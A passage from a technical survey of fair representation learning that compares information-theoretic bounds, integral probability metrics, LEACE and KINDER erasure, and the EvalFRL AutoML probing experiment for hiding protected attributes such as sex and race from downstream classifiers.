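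This estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, but a certificate needs an upper bound. As with a trained adversary's balanced accuracy, a weak predictor makes the estimate too low. For the two yes/no columns that agree in group 0 and disagree in group 1, logistic regression can do no better than assign everyone a probability of one half for each group, so the estimate is zero. The true mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum.

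An encoder trained against such a predictor can lower the estimate either by removing information or by rearranging it so that the predictor can no longer recover it. *FairEnc* (2026), which describes a system for detecting glaucoma from eye images and text, makes the same objection to popular neural estimators such as MINE and InfoNCE. These estimators maximize a lower bound, which is suitable for increasing information but not for removing it.

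### Upper bounds from compression

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found an upper bound that needs no adversary. If the encoder computes Z from X and random noise alone, then

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S).

The first term is all the information Z contains about a person's record. The second is the information Z adds about the record when the person's group is already known. The difference is the information Z contains about the group.

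To bound the second term, they train a decoder to reconstruct X from both Z and S. The worse the reconstruction, the higher the bound. Training therefore compresses Z while keeping the reconstruction good. Since the decoder already has S, the encoder can drop information about the group without making the reconstruction worse. The bound also contains the uncertainty about X given S, which is hard to estimate. Training can ignore this term because it doesn't depend on the encoder, but a producer needs it to state a guaranteed maximum.

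On Adult, new adversaries trained on the finished representations guessed people's sex correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the larger group. The figures for two earlier methods were 88.2% and 88.8%. Income predictions were 84.2% accurate, the same as with the better of those methods. The method with the 88.8% figure was adversarial, and its own adversary had done badly during training, but a new one could easily recover people's sex from the finished representations.

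The method in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) lets the user set limits on information and automatically adjusts the training weights to meet them. One of its two measures compares the encoder's output for each person with a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard bell curve. The average divergence from this reference is always an upper bound on I(Z; S), but it counts everything Z contains about a person. In one experiment on Adult, the bound was 9.95 nats, while the measured information about sex was 0.08 nats. The bound guaranteed nothing, because information about sex in that dataset can't exceed 0.63 nats.

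Their second measure is tighter but uses an adversary, so it is an upper bound only if the adversary is optimal. The measured information rose and fell with the parity gaps of logistic regression classifiers. But even if 0.08 nats is exact, it guarantees only that the gap on Adult is at most 0.43, which is well above the gap of about 0.2 for a perfect predictor of income.

### FCRL: estimating information by matching

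Gupta and colleagues' method, FCRL (Fair Contrastive Representation Learner), starts from the same identity that Moyer and colleagues used and bounds the first term with a bell curve, as Song and colleagues did. For the second term, it replaces the decoder with a matching task.

The task takes one person's record x and the representations of M people from that person's group, one of which is the person's own. A learned function f scores how well each representation fits the record. The estimate is the average of

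ln [ exp f(z, x, s) / ((1/M) Σⱼ exp f(zⱼ, x, s)) ],

where z is the person's own representation and the sum runs over all M candidates. The estimate is high if the function can pick out the right one. Knowing the group doesn't help, because all candidates belong to it, so success reflects only the other information in Z. This avoids having to reconstruct every column of the record. The estimate cannot exceed ln M, however, which is 4.6 nats for 100 candidates. If Z contains more than that, the upper bound on I(Z; S) is too high by at least the difference.

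FCRL also changes the encoder's training objective. Earlier methods rewarded information about the label Y, but when base rates differ between groups, some of that information is also information about the group S. FCRL rewards only the information Z adds about Y once S is known. On Adult, this sharply lowered the parity gap with only a small loss of accuracy. The objective can fail if Y depends on a combination of X and S but on neither alone, because Z may then be useless to a consumer who doesn't have S.

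The main experiments used twice the proper weight on the matching term because this worked better. The penalty is then I(Z; X) − 2 I(Z; X | S), which is lower than the information it is meant to limit. A small penalty no longer guarantees a small parity gap, so the results are evidence about the training method more than about the guarantee.

They compared FCRL with five other methods on Adult and on Heritage Health, where they divided patients into nine age groups. Every representation had eight numbers per person. For each method, they trained encoders with many settings, trained classifiers on the resulting representations, and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap over five runs. They then scored how much of the feasible range of accuracy and fairness each method covered. A method would score 1 if it did as well as someone who knew all the true labels and changed as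 few as possible to meet each limit on the gap.

| Method | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, neural network | Adult, random forest | Heritage Health, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.319 |
| MIFR (Song and others) | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.202 |
| CVIB (Moyer and others) | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.089 | not applicable |
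| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.156 |

FCRL did best throughout, and its score hardly depended on the classifier. LAFTR's score on Adult fell by more than half when a random forest replaced logistic regression. One would expect this drop if LAFTR's adversary had hidden information from simple predictors without removing it. LAFTR has no score on Heritage Health because it handles only two groups.

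### Information that the adversaries missed

The two methods at the bottom of the table are adversarial, and their inventors had reported that they removed almost all information about sex from Adult. Gupta and colleagues got the same result at first, when a network of the same design as the training adversary could not predict sex from the representations. They then applied standard scaling, a routine step that gives each column an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the same kind of network predicted sex easily.

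Scaling is reversible, so it can't add information. The groups' representations must already have differed before scaling, but in a way that the network had trouble learning from. For instance, a column that was 0.5000 for every man and 0.5001 for every woman would reveal everyone's sex, but a network starting from ordinary random weights would barely respond to such a small difference. Building a similar scaling step into the adversary during training helped little, perhaps because the encoder learned to encode group membership in other ways that the adversary couldn't detect. Some of these representations led to larger parity gaps than the raw data did.

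The worst affected methods had encoders without randomness. FCRL and the methods of Moyer and Song add random noise to Z, which masks very small differences.

### Estimating information in many dimensions

A producer could avoid predictors by dividing the possible values of Z into cells and counting how many people from each group fall in each cell. This works when Z takes only three values. But if Z has eight numbers and the producer cuts each into five ranges, there are 390,625 cells for the 30,000 training records in Adult. Most cells are empty, and many of the others contain one person, so they appear to predict group perfectly. With finer cells, Z would appear to determine everyone's group even if it were unrelated to group.

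Neural estimators do not use cells, but they have other problems. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that a lower bound computed from N samples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats if it must hold with 99% confidence for every distribution. The number of samples needed to guarantee a lower bound therefore grows exponentially with the size of the bound. This does not prevent measuring information about a two-valued attribute, which is at most 0.693 nats. But it affects the methods of Moyer and Gupta, because they subtract a lower bound on the information about a person's whole record, and that information can be large.

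Subtracting one large number from another also magnifies errors. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the measured information was 0.08 nats about sex and 9.94 about everything else. Their sum should not exceed the upper bound of 9.95, but it is 10.02. At least one of the figures must be slightly wrong, and the discrepancy of 0.07 is nearly as large as the measured information about sex.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that the variance of estimators such as MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In their tests, existing estimators also violated basic properties of mutual information, including the rule that processing data can't add information. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three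 families of estimators and found that each beat the others on some kinds of data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports good estimates from as few as 256 samples with 500 dimensions, provided that a few underlying factors account for the dependence. It adds that there are no accepted tests for detecting when a neural estimator has failed.

The encoder can be designed to make mutual information easier to compute. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) uses artificial neurons that switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Each neuron has only two values, so the producer can calculate the information directly. Other researchers have used different measures, such as kernel distances and chi-squared information.

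### How loose the bounds are in practice

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information bounds could replace an adversary in a system that guarantees a chosen limit on the parity gap. Of the four upper bounds they considered, Luo, Wang and colleagues chose the first bound of Song and colleagues, which counts everything in Z, because it always holds. FCRL's bound tended to be too low, because it reuses the same records as candidates and so overstates the term it subtracts.

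On Adult they asked for a gap of at most 0.2 with 90% confidence, which by Gupta and colleagues' theorem requires the information to stay below 0.0044 nats. The system met this limit, but the actual gaps were close to zero and predictions were poor, because Z could contain no more than 0.0044 nats about anything, including income. The inequality that limits unfairness also implies that a classifier's true-positive rate for high earners could exceed its false-positive rate by at most about 0.11.

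In a plot of many encoders, the upper bound on the information was well above the amount that the theorem requires for the observed parity gap, and the difference grew as the parity gap approached zero. Some of this difference comes from using the bound that counts everything, and the rest comes from the theorem.

Luo and colleagues examined the theorem separately using an example from FCRL's results on Adult. One representation had about 0.035 nats of information and an observed gap of about 0.15, but the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.15 only at 0.0025 nats or below. They concluded that 0.035 nats would have been enough, which overstates the result because 0.15 is the gap of one trained classifier, and another consumer's classifier could have a larger gap. Without the unnecessary factor of two in the proof, the theorem would guarantee a gap of at most 0.15 at about 0.010 nats and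 at most 0.28 at 0.035 nats.

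## Guarantees that hold only against some kinds of predictor

The total variation distance bounds the unfairness of every classifier, but a data producer can rarely compute it from real data, and the information bounds used in its place are often too loose to be useful. The producer can instead give a weaker guarantee that limits the unfairness of only one kind of classifier, such as linear models.

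### Measuring what some functions can detect

Suppose a classifier approves a person whose representation is z with probability f(z). Its demographic parity gap is the difference between the average of f in group 0 and its average in group 1. Given a class F of functions, an integral probability metric is the largest such difference that any function in the class can produce:

d(F) = max over f in F of |E₀ f(Z) − E₁ f(Z)|,

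where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the two groups. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this is the total variation distance. A smaller class gives a number that is easier to estimate, but it limits only the classifiers in that class.

The result can also depend on which numbers the encoder uses to represent the values of Z. In the three-value example, suppose the numbers are −1, 0 and 1. The linear function (1 + z)/2 averages 0.35 in group 0 and 0.65 in group 1. This difference of 0.30 is the largest that any function with values between 0 and 1 can show. If the encoder instead uses 0 for the first value, 1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, the largest difference for a linear function with values between 0 and 1 drops to 0.003, although Z still distinguishes the same people. A bank that approves everyone whose number is below 0.005 still has a gap of 0.30 between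 the two groups' approval rates.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the best-known metric of this type that needs no search for the best function. It uses a kernel k, which measures how similar two records are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by a width parameter. The class F contains smooth functions built from the kernel, with a cap of 1 on their norm, a measure of how steep and wiggly they are. The squared MMD is then

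E k(Z₀, Z₀′) + E k(Z₁, Z₁′) − 2 E k(Z₀, Z₁),

the average similarity of two people within each group, compared with that of two people from different groups.

With the values −1, 0 and 1, the three-value representation has an MMD of 0.39 for a kernel of width 1 and 0.06 for a kernel of width 10. The worst parity gap is 0.30 either way, so an MMD means little unless the producer also states the kernel. A function with norm c can have a gap of at most c times the MMD, but a rule that jumps from refusal to approval at a cut-off has no finite norm under the Gaussian kernel, so this bound does not cover it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, consider the class of functions with a finite norm under this kernel too small. They consider the class used for the Wasserstein distance too large, since it includes all functions that change by at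 most one unit per unit of distance. With eight numbers per person, halving the error in an estimated Wasserstein distance can take 512 times as many records.

### Usable information

Mutual information also has a version restricted to a chosen class of predictors, called usable information. Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) built on it. It is the previous section's lower bound on mutual information (the uncertainty about S minus a predictor's cross-entropy), computed with the best predictor in the class. When the three-value representation uses the values −1, 0 and 1, logistic regression can use all 0.066 nats of its information about S. When the values are 0, 1 and 0.01, it can use only about 0.000005 nats.

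Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. A consumer who renumbers the values 0, 0.01 and 1 as −1, 1 and 0 restores the full 0.066 nats. A guarantee that holds only against some kinds of predictor may therefore fail after further processing, whereas the bound based on total variation distance still holds.

### LEACE: defeating linear predictors

LEACE (LEAst-squares Concept Erasure) edits a finished representation so that no linear predictor can guess the protected attribute better than a constant. Belrose and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds exactly when both groups have the same average representation. This is the same as zero covariance between S and each column of Z, because that covariance is the difference between the group averages multiplied by the two groups' shares of the population.

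The proof that equal averages are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality. The loss used to train linear predictors is convex, so a predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss at its average prediction for that group. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction for the group's average record. If both groups have the same average record, a constant guess equal to that prediction does at least as well as the linear predictor.

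To prove the converse, we can start with a logistic regression's best constant guess and let the prediction vary slightly along the line between the group averages. The loss then falls at a rate proportional to the distance between the averages, so if no such change lowers the loss, the averages must be equal.

Many edits would equalize the averages, and LEACE picks the one that changes the records least in mean squared distance. It first rescales the data so that the columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then removes the direction along which the group averages differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, with overall average μ and covariance matrix Σ, the new record is

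r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE removes one dimension for a two-valued attribute. In an experiment on hiding 18 parts of speech in a language model, it removed 17. An older method, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the directions the probe used, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

### What equal averages leave open

A two-dimensional example shows how much information about the group can remain after LEACE. The first column is 1 or 3 in group 0 and 3 or 5 in group 1. The second is −1 or 1 in group 0 and −3 or 3 in group 1. All combinations are equally common, so the group averages are (2, 0) and (4, 0). LEACE sets the first column to 3 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged, because its average is already 0 in both groups.

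No linear predictor trained with a convex loss can now beat a constant guess. But a consumer who squares the second column gets 1 for everyone in group 0 and 9 for everyone in group 1. Approving only people whose squared value is above 4 gives a parity gap of 1.

Even a linear score can lead to unequal decisions once the consumer adds a cut-off. Approving people whose second column is above 2 accepts half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, a gap of 0.5. Belrose and colleagues also state that their condition is equivalent to statistical parity for every linear classifier, but they define parity as equal average scores, not equal decisions. Groups with the same average score can have very different approval rates. If 99% of group 0 score 1 and the rest −99, while 99% of group 1 score −1 and the rest 99, both groups average 0, but approving positive scores accepts 99% of group 0 and 1% of group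 1.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on representations of short biographies from the language model BERT, with gender as the protected attribute and profession as the label. After the edit, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true-positive rates between men and women, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations. The gap after refitting matters more for a released representation, because every data consumer trains a new classifier.

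Making group averages equal can also create differences between people with the same true label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that when base rates differ, a linear score that is useful for the task must then differ by group among these people. Take the two groups of loan applicants with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose that repayers score one point higher than defaulters on average in each group. If people with the same label had the same average score in both groups, group A's overall average would be 0.2 points higher than group B's. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so repayers in group A must score 0.2 points lower on average than repayers in group B.

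He and colleagues also tested LEACE on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. After LEACE was applied, a predictor could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant equalizes averages within each true label, and it recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost under LEACE. Like the earlier bounds for equalized odds, it requires the consumer's labels.

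LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will do no better than chance, but only on the data used to fit the edit. As He and colleagues point out, a chance-level result on those data is therefore not evidence that the edit succeeded.

### The sigmoid and ReLU metrics

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, looked for a small class of functions that would also control the fairness of predictors outside it. The producer doesn't know which functions consumers will use, because they choose their models after the producer has finished. A very large class would be slow to compute with and would make the estimates less stable.

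Their metric, the sIPM, uses only sigmoids, functions of the form σ(θ·z + μ) that rise smoothly from 0 to 1 in one direction. During training, the encoder minimizes the largest difference between the two groups' average values on any sigmoid, plus a penalty for losing useful information. They proved that if the sIPM is exactly zero, the two groups' representations have identical distributions, so every classifier built on them has a parity gap of zero. This is true because the shares of a group beyond every cut-off, in every direction, determine its whole distribution.

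The sIPM equals the largest parity gap of any linear classifier with a cut-off. A sigmoid is an average of many cut-offs, so its group difference can't be larger than the largest one among those cut-offs. A steep enough sigmoid is almost a cut-off itself, so the sIPM can't be smaller than the largest gap either.

In practice the sIPM is never exactly zero, and a small value doesn't guarantee a small gap between the groups for every classifier. Suppose Z is a whole number from 1 to 100, with group 0 spread evenly over the odd numbers and group 1 over the even ones. No single cut-off separates the groups by more than 0.02, so the sIPM is 0.02, but a classifier that checks whether Z is odd has a gap of 1. Kim and colleagues' bounds for small values cover predictors that sums of sigmoids approximate well, and they apply to averages of powers of the predictor's output, not to yes-or-no decisions.

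Park and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the ReLU function, which is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line. Their bound covers predictors that are smooth to a degree β, roughly the number of times one can differentiate them. With d numbers per person, the group difference of any such predictor (after scaling) is at most

c × (ReLU metric)^(2β/(d + 3)) if β is below (d + 3)/2, and c × (ReLU metric) if β is above it.

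The constant c depends on β and d, and the theorem gives no value for it, so a producer can't use the bound as a certificate. The exponent also makes the bound shrink slowly as the metric falls. With eight numbers per person and β = 1, a ReLU metric of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.28 times c, and reducing that to 0.1 times c would require a metric of about 0.000003. Predictors with β above 5.5 don't have this problem, but a hard cut-off isn't smooth to any degree.

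The ReLU metric is much easier to estimate than the Wasserstein distance. Its estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, whatever the record length d, so halving the error takes four times as many records.

The two-dimensional example after LEACE shows how the class of functions changes the result.

| Functions compared | Largest group difference | What it limits |
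|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | Average scores of linear models |
| ReLU, with records scaled to fit the metric | 0.33 | Smooth predictors, up to an unknown constant |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | Linear classifiers with any cut-off |
| Gaussian kernel of width 1 (MMD) | 0.97 | Functions in the kernel's class, in proportion to their norm |
| All functions from 0 to 1 | 1 | Every classifier |

### Age and other continuous attributes

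All of these metrics compare groups, but an attribute such as age has no natural groups. Researchers have to split people at some age, as they did with Heritage Health, and any split can hide unfairness. Suppose equal numbers of people are 20, 40, 60 and 80 years old, and Z is 1 for those aged 20 or 80 and 0 for the others. If the producer splits people at 50, half of each group has Z = 1, so the total variation distance between the groups is zero. The linear correlation between Z and age is also zero. But a lender who approves only people with Z = 0 refuses everyone aged 20 or 80.

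In *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) proposed the Rényi maximum correlation, the highest correlation that any function of Z can have with any function of S. It is zero only if Z and S are independent. It is 0.36 in the three-value example and 1 in the age example, where age determines Z completely. Finding the pair of functions with the highest correlation is hard in general, so they train with an approximation.

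Distance covariance needs no such search. It checks whether people who are far apart in age also tend to be far apart in Z. The squared version is

E[|Z − Z′| |S − S′|] + E|Z − Z′| E|S − S′| − 2 E[|Z − Z′| |S − S″|],

where the primes mark other people drawn at random. This is zero exactly when Z and S are independent. In the age example, with age in steps of 20 years, it is 0.75 + 0.625 − 1.25 = 0.125. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) describes an encoder that uses distance covariance as a training penalty and computes it separately within each true label, with equalized odds as the aim. The measure is a relative of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which uses MMD to compare how Z and S occur together with how they would occur if they were independent.

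*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) instead extends integral probability metrics by averaging them over the values of the attribute. This average can be low even when Z differs greatly for a small group. For example, if 1% of people have an age at which Z differs completely from everyone else's, the average may be only about 0.01.

### KINDER and the claim to cover all predictors

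Belrose and colleagues considered only linear erasure. Earlier researchers had tried kernels, but an edit fitted with one kernel did not work well against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding an attribute from nonlinear predictors in general, without damaging the representation, requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the records could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

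*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), however, presents a three-step method with a guarantee that holds for every function of the edited representation.

1. It converts each representation into between 128 and 1,024 new columns of the form cos(ω·z + b), with random ω and b. These random Fourier features approximate the Gaussian kernel, so a linear edit of the new columns can remove nonlinear differences in the old ones.
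2. It keeps a running average of the new columns for each group, called a prototype. Higher-order versions add prototypes for the groups' covariances and higher moments.
3. It finds the main directions in which the groups' prototypes differ and removes them.

The guarantee for all functions comes from a theorem with a strong assumption. It assumes that each person's record is an affine transformation of a hidden record W that is independent of group membership. The transformation multiplies W by a matrix and adds a vector, both fixed for each group. Under this assumption, removing every direction in which the groups' transformations differ leaves a representation that is independent of group membership.

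The original two-dimensional example, before LEACE, satisfies this assumption. Let W be two independent coin flips, each −1 or 1. Group 0's record is (2 + W₁, W₂) and group 1's is (4 + W₁, 3W₂). The two groups' transformations of W differ in both columns, so the theorem's edit removes both columns and everyone gets the same record. The result is perfectly fair but useless, even though the coin flips reveal nothing about the group.

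The theorem also concerns a different edit from the one in the experiments. That edit removes directions from the original representation and requires knowing all of them, whereas KINDER estimates prototypes in the random columns. For KINDER's own edit, Mogharabin and colleagues prove only that the chosen prototypes no longer differ between groups, which follows directly from removing the directions in which they differed. Independence also requires the prototypes to determine each group's entire distribution, which a few averages and moments generally don't do. Mogharabin and colleagues acknowledge that how far the guarantee extends depends on the choice of prototypes.

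After LEACE, the second column in the example still contains the four values −3, −1, 1 and 3. First-order KINDER would remove one direction from the hundreds of random columns, but the four values would almost certainly remain distinct. A classifier that looks up the nearest known record could therefore still identify everyone's group.

Their measurements also show that dependence remains. On Moji, a collection of tweets with dialect as the protected attribute, first-order KINDER reduced HSIC to 0.975 of its value before the edit, second-order to 0.687 and third-order to 0.433. The third-order version also changed the representation much more.

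KINDER did well in several comparisons with other erasure methods. On the biographies, it reduced the largest gap in true-positive rates for any profession from 47.3 to 41.5 percentage points, compared with 45.2 for LEACE. LEACE reduced the average gap more, from 16.2 to 14.5, compared with 15.2 for KINDER. When the task was to predict deaths from hospital records, KINDER reduced a combined measure of racial gaps from 23.2 to 15.4 in the main experiment. In a second evaluation, with three random seeds and newly chosen settings, the measure was higher with KINDER (22.1) than without it (20.6).

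### When a restricted guarantee is worth having

The main argument for restricted guarantees is that producers can compute them. LEACE needs only averages and covariances, and the ReLU metric is easy to estimate even when records are long. Many consumers also use simple models. A bank that fits a logistic regression to get accurate predictions has no reason to search for hidden traces of the protected attribute, and removing the linear traces makes it harder for the bank to discriminate by accident.

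But the producer can't choose the consumer's model, and the choice matters. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test on income records from Alabama that used the same representations with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. An edit that removes only linear correlation with the protected attribute worked best for logistic regression. Both tree methods are common for this kind of data, so a consumer may use a model that a linear guarantee doesn't cover without intending to discriminate, and a consumer who does want to discriminate can choose one deliberately.

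A regulator could close this gap by allowing only models within the guaranteed class. It would then have to check every consumer's classifier, including any processing applied to Z first, which is much of the work a fair representation was supposed to save. FARE, a later method, restricts the encoder instead, so its certificate can cover every downstream classifier.

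## Testing representations by automated attack: the EvalFRL experiment

A data producer who cannot limit the unfairness of every classifier can still test the finished representation by attacking it. The usual attack is a probe, a predictor trained on Z to guess the protected attribute. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews this technique, which is popular for studying what language models encode and has well-known weaknesses.

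A consumer could use a probe's guesses as decisions, just as it could use a trained adversary's. So if a probe's balanced accuracy on new people is BA, the worst parity gap is at least 2 BA − 1, apart from sampling error.

### New probes after adversarial training

An adversary's score is much less trustworthy when the adversary takes part in training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on tweets for two tasks, judging whether a tweet was positive or negative and detecting whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age. Each group made up half the data, so random guessing was right 50% of the time.

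By the end of training on the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race had fallen to 49.0%. A new network of the same design, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%. The last two accuracies prove worst parity gaps of at least 0.12 and 0.19, whereas the adversary's accuracy had suggested a gap of about zero.

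| Encoder's task | Protected attribute | New probe, no adversary in training | New probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, adversarial training barely helped, although the adversaries had ended up near 50% there too.

The discrepancy likely arises because the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary never finishes learning any one version of it, whereas a new probe learns from an encoder that no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder and adversary had removed the protected information from only the tweets they trained on. If so, a probe trained and tested on those tweets should have failed, but such probes were right 58.1% to 64.3% of the time.

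Stronger adversaries gave uneven results. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new probe's accuracy in predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the encoder could not learn its task. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer helped with gender but not with race. The researchers concluded that producers should always check a representation with a separately trained probe, preferably on new data.

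### How EvalFRL works

Many researchers ran such checks, but they used different numbers of probes and often did not report their settings, so their results are hard to compare. Pouget and colleagues point out that many evaluations also looked mainly at fairness and accuracy on the proxy task.

Cerrato and colleagues built a testing library, EvalFRL, that replaces the hand-picked probe with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that searches for the best combination of data preparation, model type and settings. They tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the German credit records, a bank's marketing records with age as the protected attribute, and income records from Alaska and Hawaii with race as the protected attribute. They picked those two states because AutoML predicted race from the raw data much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be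 hard to remove.

For each method and dataset, the procedure was as follows.

1. Split the data at random into training and test sets, and repeat everything below for 15 such splits.
2. Try 100 combinations of settings, each with three-fold cross-validation, and keep the one that best predicts the task's label when the fairness weight γ is zero.
3. Retrain the method from scratch with 11 values of γ from 0 to 1, minimizing (1 − γ) × prediction loss + γ × fairness loss.
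4. Take the output of the network's second-to-last layer as Z, let AutoML learn to predict the protected attribute from it, and score the result on the test set.

Each split needs 300 + 11 fits, so the whole experiment needs 223,920, rounded to 225,000 in the paper. The experiment produced 7,920 sets of representations to attack, and the 110,000 AutoML fits average about 14 models per set.

The main measure of the attack's success is AUC, the probability that the predictor gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the three-value example, the best possible AUC is 0.695.

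### What the attack recovered

| Method | How it tries to hide the attribute | Noise or coarse values in Z | Attribute largely hidden at high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Limits information in on/off neurons | Both | Yes |
| DetBinaryMI | Same, without randomness | Coarse values | Yes |
| VFAE | Noisy encoder with an MMD penalty | Noise | Yes |
| ICVAE | Compression (Moyer and colleagues) | Noise | Yes |
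| DebiasClassifier | Adversary, as in LAFTR | Neither | No |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Neither | No |
| NVP | Collects group information in one variable and sets it to zero | Neither | No |
| LFR | Prototypes, in the AIF360 version | Neither | No |

For the methods with noise or coarse values, AutoML's AUC fell towards 0.5 as γ rose. For the other four methods, it stayed well above 0.5 at many or all values of γ. This is striking because at γ = 1 the training objective no longer rewards prediction, so an encoder that gave everyone the same record would be ideal.

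DetBinaryMI is BinaryMI without the random sampling. Both hid the attribute, so coarse values can be enough without noise. VFAE and Deep Domain Confusion both penalize the maximum mean discrepancy between groups, and only VFAE, which adds noise, hid the attribute. But these two methods also differ in other ways, and Cerrato and colleagues did not run the same method once with noise or coarse values and once with neither. Another weakness is that they chose the settings for predictive performance at γ = 0. A producer who chose them to hide the attribute might have hidden more.

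### How decisions can be fair when the representation leaks

The eight methods were about equally good at producing fair decisions, and a higher γ generally made decisions fairer. Looking only at decisions would not have revealed the difference between the two halves of the table. On COMPAS, the adversarial DebiasClassifier made fair decisions at higher values of γ, but its representation still allowed AutoML to recover ethnicity.

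As mentioned earlier, Cerrato and colleagues attribute the fair decisions to poor prediction. The loan applicants, with base rates of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, show how this works. If a classifier has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f in both groups, its parity gap is

(0.6t + 0.4f) − (0.4t + 0.6f) = 0.2 (t − f).

A perfect classifier has t = 1 and f = 0, so its gap is 0.2. A weak classifier with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4 has a gap of only 0.04, regardless of what else Z contains. A consumer who later trains a better classifier on the same Z gets a larger gap.

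A good classifier can also be fair on a leaky representation because it doesn't use everything in it. In EvalFRL, a single layer turns Z into a decision, so the decision depends on a weighted sum of Z's columns. Training can make that sum similar in both groups while other combinations of the columns still reveal the group. The next consumer's classifier will use different weights, so it may be unfair.

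### The theorem on one-to-one networks

Cerrato and colleagues explain the leaks with a theorem. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix A, adds a vector b and applies an activation function σ to each number:

Z = σ(Ax + b).

Suppose σ is one-to-one, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Tanh and the sigmoid have this property. The theorem then states that I(Z; S) = I(X; S) at every layer, so the network removes no information about the protected attribute, however it is trained.

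The proof treats the whole layer as one-to-one, meaning that no two records share a value of Z. If so, anyone who could undo the encoding would know everything that X reveals about the group, and the worst parity gap would be the same for Z as for the raw data.

But the layer may not be one-to-one even when σ is, because the weight matrix can merge records before σ acts on them. With Z = tanh(x₁ + x₂), the records (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become tanh(3). On continuous data, a linear map to fewer dimensions always merges some records, which contradicts Cerrato and colleagues' claim that different records always get different representations even when Z has fewer columns than X. Such a map can also remove all the information about the group. If only the second column of X differs between groups, an encoder that outputs the tanh of the first column hides the group perfectly.

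The claim seems to come from a result about finite datasets, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. Two records x and x′ collide only if A(x − x′) = 0. For any given pair of different records, almost no choice of weights satisfies this equation, and a dataset contains only finitely many pairs. Almost all weights therefore keep every record in the dataset distinct, even if the layer has only one neuron. For continuous data, they prove only that Z contains infinite information about X. Z could still lack some of the information in X, since the exact value of one column contains infinitely many digits and may reveal nothing about the other columns.

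How much a representation reveals about group membership can depend heavily on whether it is measured on a dataset or on the population. Let x₁ follow the same standard normal distribution in both groups, let x₂ be 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1, so that X reveals everyone's group, and let the encoder output Z = tanh(x₁ + 0.01x₂). In the population, the two groups' distributions of x₁ + 0.01x₂ differ by a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the total variation distance is 0.004 and no downstream classifier can have a larger parity gap. But in a dataset of 30,000 people, everyone has a different Z, so a lookup table from Z to person gives everyone's group. Calculated on that dataset, Z contains all the information about S, as a random serial number would. The lookup table is useless for new people, who are the ones a bank makes decisions about.

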